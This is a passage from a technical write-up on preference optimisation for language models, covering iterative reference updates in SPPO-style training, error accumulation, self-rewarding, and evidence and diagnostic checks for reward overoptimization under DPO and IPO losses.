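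For instance, let a = 0.25, β = 0.1, α = 1 and λ = 1, and start from probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. After two rounds response 3 leads with 0.54, after four rounds response 2 leads with 0.76, and after six rounds response 1 leads with 0.65. Each leader is overtaken by the response that beats it, so the quality of the deployed model depends on when training stops.

This is compatible with SPPO's theorem because the average of the policies can approach the equilibrium while the individual policies keep circling it. Small deviations grow very slowly when β is large. At β = 10, a small deviation in this example takes about 22,000 rounds to grow tenfold.

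Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2<1.$$

Here P is the matrix of preference probabilities, and the norm is the largest factor by which P − ½ can stretch a vector. For the cycle above it is 0.433. With λ = 1, the two results give these limits:

| α | Oscillation near the uniform policy if β is below | Guaranteed convergence if β is above |
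|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.144 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.433 |
| 0.9 | 0.331 | 2.17 |
| 1 | any value | no value |

Neither theorem determines the outcome between the two limits. Taking fewer samples from the current model makes convergence easier, since halving λ halves the β required. But the convergence condition is hard to use for a language model, because the norm can be as large as (K − 1)/2 for K possible responses, so the general guarantee would require an enormous β. If each response ties with all but d others, the norm is at most d/2, and the condition becomes α + λd/(4β) < 1.

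### Collapse when preferences are consistent

Consistent preferences can cause the opposite problem. Suppose preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighbouring responses in the ranking have identical preference probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the policy ends up always giving the top-ranked response. With α below 1 and at least some samples from each source, other responses keep some probability, but it shrinks exponentially as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

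They argue that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this collapse, because successive rounds dilute its influence. This is true when β(1 − α) is small. Otherwise, by the fixed-point equation above, the reference retains its full influence and can keep a response common even if another has a slightly higher win rate.

Their HelpSteer simulations, which applied the exact update 3,000 times, showed both effects. For prompts with cycles, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and λ/β, although it varied a lot between prompts. For strongly transitive prompts, raising either quantity made the policy put nearly all its probability on one answer. The simulations leave out the errors a network makes when it learns the update from samples.

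### How errors carry over

In practice, each round makes some error e_t(y) in the log-ratio of a response. With a replaced reference and a fixed reward, the errors add up in the same way as the tilts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}+\sum_{t}e_t(y)+\text{constant}.$$

If the fitting errors from each round are random and independent, their sum over T rounds grows as √T while the tilt grows as T, so they matter less over time. A systematic error grows as fast as the tilt and has the same effect as a wrong reward. With a fixed reference, an exact fit removes earlier errors because the target does not depend on the previous model.

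If the samples in one round miss a response, the fit can give that response a very inaccurate probability. The earlier policy, fitted to A and B alone, gives C a probability of 0.9. If C's reward is 0, the same as A's, and β = 1, one exact fit to fresh samples with the original reference lowers this probability to 0.132. If each round instead uses the current model as the reference, starting with the faulty one, four exact fits lower it to 0.81, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.21. A probability that is too low is harder to correct, because the model may never sample that response again.

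*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same mechanism in iterative DPO. If noisy preferences have distorted a model, using that model as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective, and further rounds can amplify it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic theory, in which the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. They study a model trained with its own log-probability of a response as the reward. Each round uses REBEL's squared loss on pairs of responses from the current model, which then becomes the reference.

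Their measure of a poor start is the policy condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. A model that gives each token of that response a probability of 0.9 has a κ of about 38,000 for responses of 100 tokens. They prove that, in the worst case, a single round on n samples leaves the most likely response with a probability of at most ½ on a share of prompts of order √(κ₀/n), up to factors for the size of the policy class. For T rounds, the share of prompts on which that probability is at most 1 − δ is bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by

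$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,q^{\,T-1}}}\right),\qquad q=1+\sqrt{nc}.$$

Here c is the lowest probability of the most likely response across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the two most likely responses. The first term is a floor that only more samples per round can lower. The second term contains the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with T.

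The bound gives only limited support for repeating the fit, because rounds after the first can at most halve it. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. The fading of the second term would matter only if c described the later rounds alone. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the regularised objective.

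Fu and colleagues give a bound on how strongly a model favours its preferred response, whatever that response's quality. At β = 1, an exact round of this self-rewarding squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the three-response example, two rounds raise the probability of A, the worst response, from 0.50 to 0.87, and the average true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.16. Self-rewarding of this kind can help only where the model's most likely answer is already good.

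### Choosing how often to update the reference

A fixed reference is the safest choice when the reward is imperfect or the developer wants to preserve variety. The meaning of β stays the same, and fresh samples can correct earlier mistakes without changing the target. But some good responses may be almost impossible under the original model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues, for models that process images and text, that if training moves on to preferred responses the original model would hardly ever write, the KL divergence and the log-ratios needed to learn them become extreme. Updating the reference keeps each step moderate.

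Updating the reference slowly makes the policy take smaller steps while still limiting its total distance from the initial policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes a target that combines powers of the initial and current policies before applying the reward, and fits it by weighted supervised learning. With a fixed reward, a developer can choose β(1 − α) to set the final policy and α to set the speed. For example, β = 1 with α = 0.9 gives the same final policy as a fixed reference with β = 0.1, but each round adds only a tenth as much tilt, and reaching 90 per cent of the total takes 22 rounds. However, errors fade gradually instead of disappearing at the next exact fit, and cycles are more likely to cause oscillation than with a fixed reference at the same β.

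Full replacement suits tasks that have a reliable reward, such as tests of correctness, and where the aim is to move far from the original model. The reference stays close to the data, and successive rounds can reach responses that were once rare. However, the objective no longer limits the total change, so the developer has to limit it through the number of rounds, T. If T is known in advance, the reward is fixed and every fit is exact, using Tβ in place of β in each round makes the final policy equal to the tilted policy for β.

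## Checking for overoptimization: squared loss against logistic loss

Overoptimization occurs when the training reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly to prevent this. They argued that IPO's bounded target keeps the KL penalty effective, whereas DPO can make the penalty ineffective because its loss rewards an ever-larger gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

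*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which bases one of its training methods on IPO-MD, still relies on this argument when it states that IPO resolves DPO's overoptimization. The evidence for language models is weaker than that statement suggests, partly because overoptimization has three separate sources.

### Three sources of failure

One source of overoptimization is overfitting to a finite set of labels. A bounded target addresses this directly, because chance agreement among a few annotators then causes only a finite error.

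Probability can also move to responses that the data do not cover. An example in Azar and colleagues' appendix confirms that bounding the gap between two responses does not limit the probability of a third. Theoretical work on this problem mostly changes the penalty instead of bounding the target. *SquareχPO* (2025), for example, builds on χPO because χPO has a weaker coverage requirement.

The third source is an error in the reward, which an exact fit reproduces. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C in the three-response example their usual scores of 0, 1 and 2, but their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.5. The table shows the tilted policy for several values of β.

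| β | KL from reference | Training reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 1.028 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 1.350 | 0.556 |
| 0.7 | 0.587 | 1.570 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.915 | 1.764 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 1.609 | 2.000 | 0.500 |

The training reward rises down the table, but true quality peaks and then falls. Every fit is exact, so a better regression would not prevent the decline. Bounded targets reduce how far the model moves at a given β, but lowering β increases the movement again.

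A finite set of labels can also make the reward itself wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies a reward model fitted to M comparisons and a policy that maximises that model's score under a limit on the KL divergence. True reward at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence but eventually falls. The curve and its peak depend on M, so a KL limit that is safe for a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons may be too loose for one trained on 5,000.

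### What the bandit experiments show

Azar and colleagues ran their experiments on a bandit, a problem with a few possible responses and no prompt. They trained with the Adam optimiser on batches of nine labels, drawn with replacement from a dataset of two or three labels. In the test with three ranked responses described earlier, DPO always converged to the top response, while IPO's result depended on β.

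This shows that IPO stops by itself, but not that it yields a better policy at the same KL divergence. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's optimum puts the middle response's score exactly halfway between the other two. Full-batch gradient descent on DPO's loss also keeps it halfway, because the label it wins raises its score as much as the label it loses lowers it. DPO therefore passes through every policy that IPO can reach with some β, and then continues. A developer who stopped DPO at the same KL divergence as IPO would get an identical policy.

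Azar and colleagues also test the case of a response that never wins. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. They consider this case common in practice because a small dataset often contains a response only once.

The printed dataset cannot produce this result because it contains two contradictory labels for the first and second responses and none for the third, so neither loss would change the third response's score. The intended labels were probably that the first response beats the second and the second beats the third. With those labels, IPO's optimum would give the third response a probability of 0.19 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. But the third response would then appear in the data, so the test would not concern uncovered responses.

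Small cases like these are useful for finding the minimum of a loss because training can run until it reaches it. But they leave out the features that matter most in a language model: shared parameters, a vast number of unseen responses, and training that stops before reaching the minimum. They also have no measure of quality apart from the labels, so they can test only the first source of failure.

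### Where the squared penalty acts

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats DPO and IPO as members of one family of losses. Each loss applies a convex function f to βρ, where ρ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO uses f(z) = −log σ(z), and IPO uses f(z) = (z − ½)², up to a constant factor. The family also includes SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), whose hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is zero once z reaches 1.

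A Taylor expansion around ρ = 0, where training starts, separates two effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term rewards wider gaps, while the last term penalises them. For IPO the expansion is exact, so the penalty keeps its full strength however wide the gap becomes. For DPO the second derivative falls from ¼ at z = 0 to only 0.007 at z = 5, so the penalty fades as the gap widens. The argument for a bounded target is sound insofar as it relies on this difference.

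However, as in DRO, the penalty acts like a KL penalty only on fresh samples. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y. If both responses come independently from μ, the gradient of the squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\tfrac12\rho^2\right]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\ell(y)\big]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

When μ is the current policy, the average of ∇log π under μ is zero, and the rest is twice the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). If μ is instead the reference policy, this holds only at the start of training.

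Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute much of the overoptimization in offline training to the second term. Under the reference policy, −E[ℓ(y)] equals KL(π_ref‖π), which is never negative, so descent along this term lowers the probability of the responses in the data. The first term offsets this effect, and the two terms cancel exactly if every response in the data has lost probability by the same factor. The squared penalty therefore neither causes nor reverses such a uniform fall. This holds for both IPO and DPO.

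They illustrate the problem with four responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and whose rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They measure the cosine similarity between the penalty's gradient and the KL gradient, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. When each response has its own score and the policy is at its optimum, the similarity is 0.91 for β = 1 and −0.05 for β = 0.05. Far from the reference, a gradient step that reduces the squared penalty therefore no longer reduces the KL divergence.

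Their remedy weights each pair by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the reference, and caps the weight. This makes old pairs count roughly as fresh ones would. Pairs the current policy would hardly ever produce lose their influence, which has an effect similar to early stopping.

The overoptimization test used Llama-3.2-3B, trained on TL;DR for two passes over the data at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A larger "gold" reward model labelled the preference pairs and later evaluated the summaries. At β = 0.01, DPO, DPO with a supervised term and DPO with a length penalty all overoptimized. Their performance peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of training and then declined. χPO and the weighted method, IS-DPO, avoided this, and IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30.

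The same model labels the data and scores the results, so the decline cannot come from a difference between the labelling and evaluation criteria. It must come from the limited number of labels, from responses the data does not cover, or from both. The reweighting also applies to IPO in theory, but the experiments cover only logistic losses, so they do not show whether IPO would have declined less.

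### DPO, IPO and SLiC on language models in 2024

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared all three losses on language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, using seven values of β for each loss and size to vary the KL divergence. They evaluated each model at four points during one pass over the data and again at the end. GPT-4 judged the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

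Win rates rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence for all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The 1B models reached much higher KL divergences at the same β and overoptimized almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO seemed less prone to overoptimization and generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. At 6.9B, its win rate showed little or no decline.

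Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF with a separate reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve with a peak more strongly than they support this particular formula.

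Two of their findings matter for monitoring a run. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so long answers are only one form of overoptimization.

They also tested the second source of failure on its own. A small recurrent network chose among three actions at each step of a branching tree, much as a language model chooses tokens. It learned from three demonstrations and then from a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to a few paths absent from the data. The runs were noisy, but the pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The bounded target did not prevent this, as expected from the algebra.

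### Equal β does not mean equal KL

The comparison in favour of IPO is at equal β, and β has a different scale in the two losses. Suppose annotators prefer one response with probability ½ + ε, where ε is small. IPO fits a gap of ε/β and DPO a gap of about 4ε/β. IPO at a given β therefore moves the policy about as far as DPO does at 4β. For a preference of 0.99, DPO's gap is more than nine times IPO's. (The IPO formula in Rafailov and colleagues' paper has a target of 1/β instead of 1/(2β), which would halve these ratios.)

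The formulas therefore predict a lower KL divergence for IPO at the same β, even if IPO performs no better at a given KL divergence. This could also explain why IPO shows no decline at 6.9B, since the seven values of β may not have moved it far enough from the reference model to pass its peak.

The comparison is fairer when each loss is tuned separately, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses for offline preference pairs, testing at least six values of β for each and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The table gives the β at which DPO and IPO each scored best.

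| Model and task | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In every case, IPO's best β was two to ten times smaller than DPO's, so comparing them at the same β would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

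After tuning, the two losses performed almost equally well. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred IPO's summaries to the dataset's in 91.4 per cent of 500 comparisons and DPO's in 91.2 per cent. On Arena-Hard, the 8B models scored 19.1 with IPO and 19.0 with DPO. IPO had the best length-corrected AlpacaEval score of all eight losses with Mistral 7B, but no consistent lead elsewhere. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted AlpacaEval scores against KL divergence for the 8B model, the losses' confidence intervals overlapped. On this evidence, IPO's advantage mostly disappears at equal KL, although the intervals don't rule out a small difference.

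The size of IPO's targets helps explain this. At β = 0.001, the target gap for a pair is 500, which means multiplying the ratio of two probabilities by e^500. One pass over the data is unlikely to produce such a large change. DPO has no target, but the weight on a pair falls as its gap grows, and at β = 0.01 and a gap of 500 it is only 1.3 per cent of its starting value. The two losses therefore widen gaps over a similar range, and the learning rate and the number of steps probably limit the KL divergence more than either loss does.

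Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between losses that depend only on the gap and losses that set a target for each response. Cal-DPO, for instance, adds to a logistic loss the same two squared targets that SPPO uses for a labelled pair, 1/(2β) for the preferred response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. These targets should keep the two responses from both becoming less likely. But Cal-DPO scored 15.2 on Arena-Hard with the 8B model, about four points below DPO and IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which leaves less for ranking difficult pairs. In their tests, the losses differed little on tasks that were very easy or very hard for the model.

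### Other evidence and confounders

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as a way to strengthen the KL constraint, but also notes that offline preference methods commonly show humped curves, whatever the variant. IPO has no clear advantage under repeated training either. Over Wu and colleagues' three rounds, its AlpacaEval score fell more than DPO's, yet PairRM, which had labelled the training pairs, ranked the final IPO model above SPPO's. Rating well with the training judge while declining on an independent benchmark is a sign of overoptimization, which IPO's bounded target did not prevent.

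The strongest result in IPO's favour comes from Calandriello and colleagues' experiments, where online IPO beat online DPO. Both methods trained on fresh samples, where the squared penalty does act as a KL penalty, but the comparison was not at equal KL.

Several differences between these studies make their results hard to combine:

- **Length.** The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so a model that writes longer answers has a higher KL divergence even if it changes each token's probability by the same amount. Many judges also prefer long answers.
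- **Sampling settings.** Rafailov and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 and only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which favours likely responses and gives a different figure from the KL divergence of the full policy.
- **Sample size.** With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points between two models takes about 5,000 prompts each, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts.

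### A checking procedure

Developers can run the following checks to see whether squared loss helps on a particular task. The checks require a way to score new responses and a quality measure not used in training, such as human ratings, correctness tests or a judge trained on different data.

1. **Tune each loss separately.** Try at least six values of β and several learning rates for each loss. Extend the range until quality has clearly peaked and started to fall, because a curve that is still rising says nothing about overoptimization. Save several checkpoints from each run, including some from the first quarter of training.
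2. **Measure the KL divergence on fresh samples.** Sample from the trained model at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, and average the log-ratio. Adding π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio reduces the random variation when the model is close to the reference, and does not change the expected result. The ratio has to be this way up. Nguyen and colleagues print it inverted, which would add the χ² divergence and, in the three-response example at β = 1, turn a KL divergence of 0.323 into 1.07.
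3. **Plot quality against KL divergence.** Use the independent measure, and record the average length and the training reward for each checkpoint as well. Compare the best quality that each loss reaches at several fixed KL divergences. A loss with a higher curve makes better use of the KL divergence. If the curves coincide but one loss stops nearer the peak at its usual settings, that loss is merely easier to tune.
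4. **Track the log-probabilities of preferred responses.** Use held-out pairs. A fall is not a failure in itself. If the reference policy learned from the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is close to −KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as this average fell, and declined only past a certain point. The warning sign is a continued fall after quality has peaked.
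5. **Compute the residual in three places.** For two responses to a prompt, the residual is the reward difference minus β times the difference in log-ratios. Measure it on training pairs, on held-out pairs from the same source and on pairs of fresh samples from the model, always with the training reward. For IPO, use the difference in win rates against μ in place of the reward difference. For DPO, compare the judge's preferences with the sigmoid of β times the gap.

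The missing-response example shows why the last check needs fresh samples. The policy that answers C 90 per cent of the time has zero residual on A and B, the only pair in the data. If C's reward is −10, the reward difference between C and B is −11, but the policy's log-ratios imply a difference of 3.1. The residual on that pair is therefore about −14, and a small batch of fresh samples would reveal it.

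| Pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Residual small on training pairs, large on held-out pairs | Overfitting to finite labels |
| Residual small on held-out pairs, large on fresh samples; preferred responses still losing probability | Probability moving to uncovered responses |
| Residual small everywhere; training reward rising while independent quality falls | Wrong reward |
| Residual large even on training pairs | Training stopped before reaching the targets, or the model cannot match them |

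More than one source can be present at once. The first three patterns are clearest when the fit is close, while models tuned with a very small β will usually show the last. In that case the size of the residual is not very informative, so it is more useful to check whether the log-ratios rank responses correctly on each of the three sets. If ranking is good on held-out pairs but close to chance on fresh samples, the model has moved too far from its data.

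In single-label datasets, even a perfect fit leaves a large residual on each label. Averaging the residuals over many pairs with similar predicted gaps removes most of this noise. A wrong reward is the hardest problem to detect, because every check that uses the training reward can still pass. Only the independent measure can reveal it, and a judge used for that measure will also miss it if it shares the reward model's preference for long or flattering answers.
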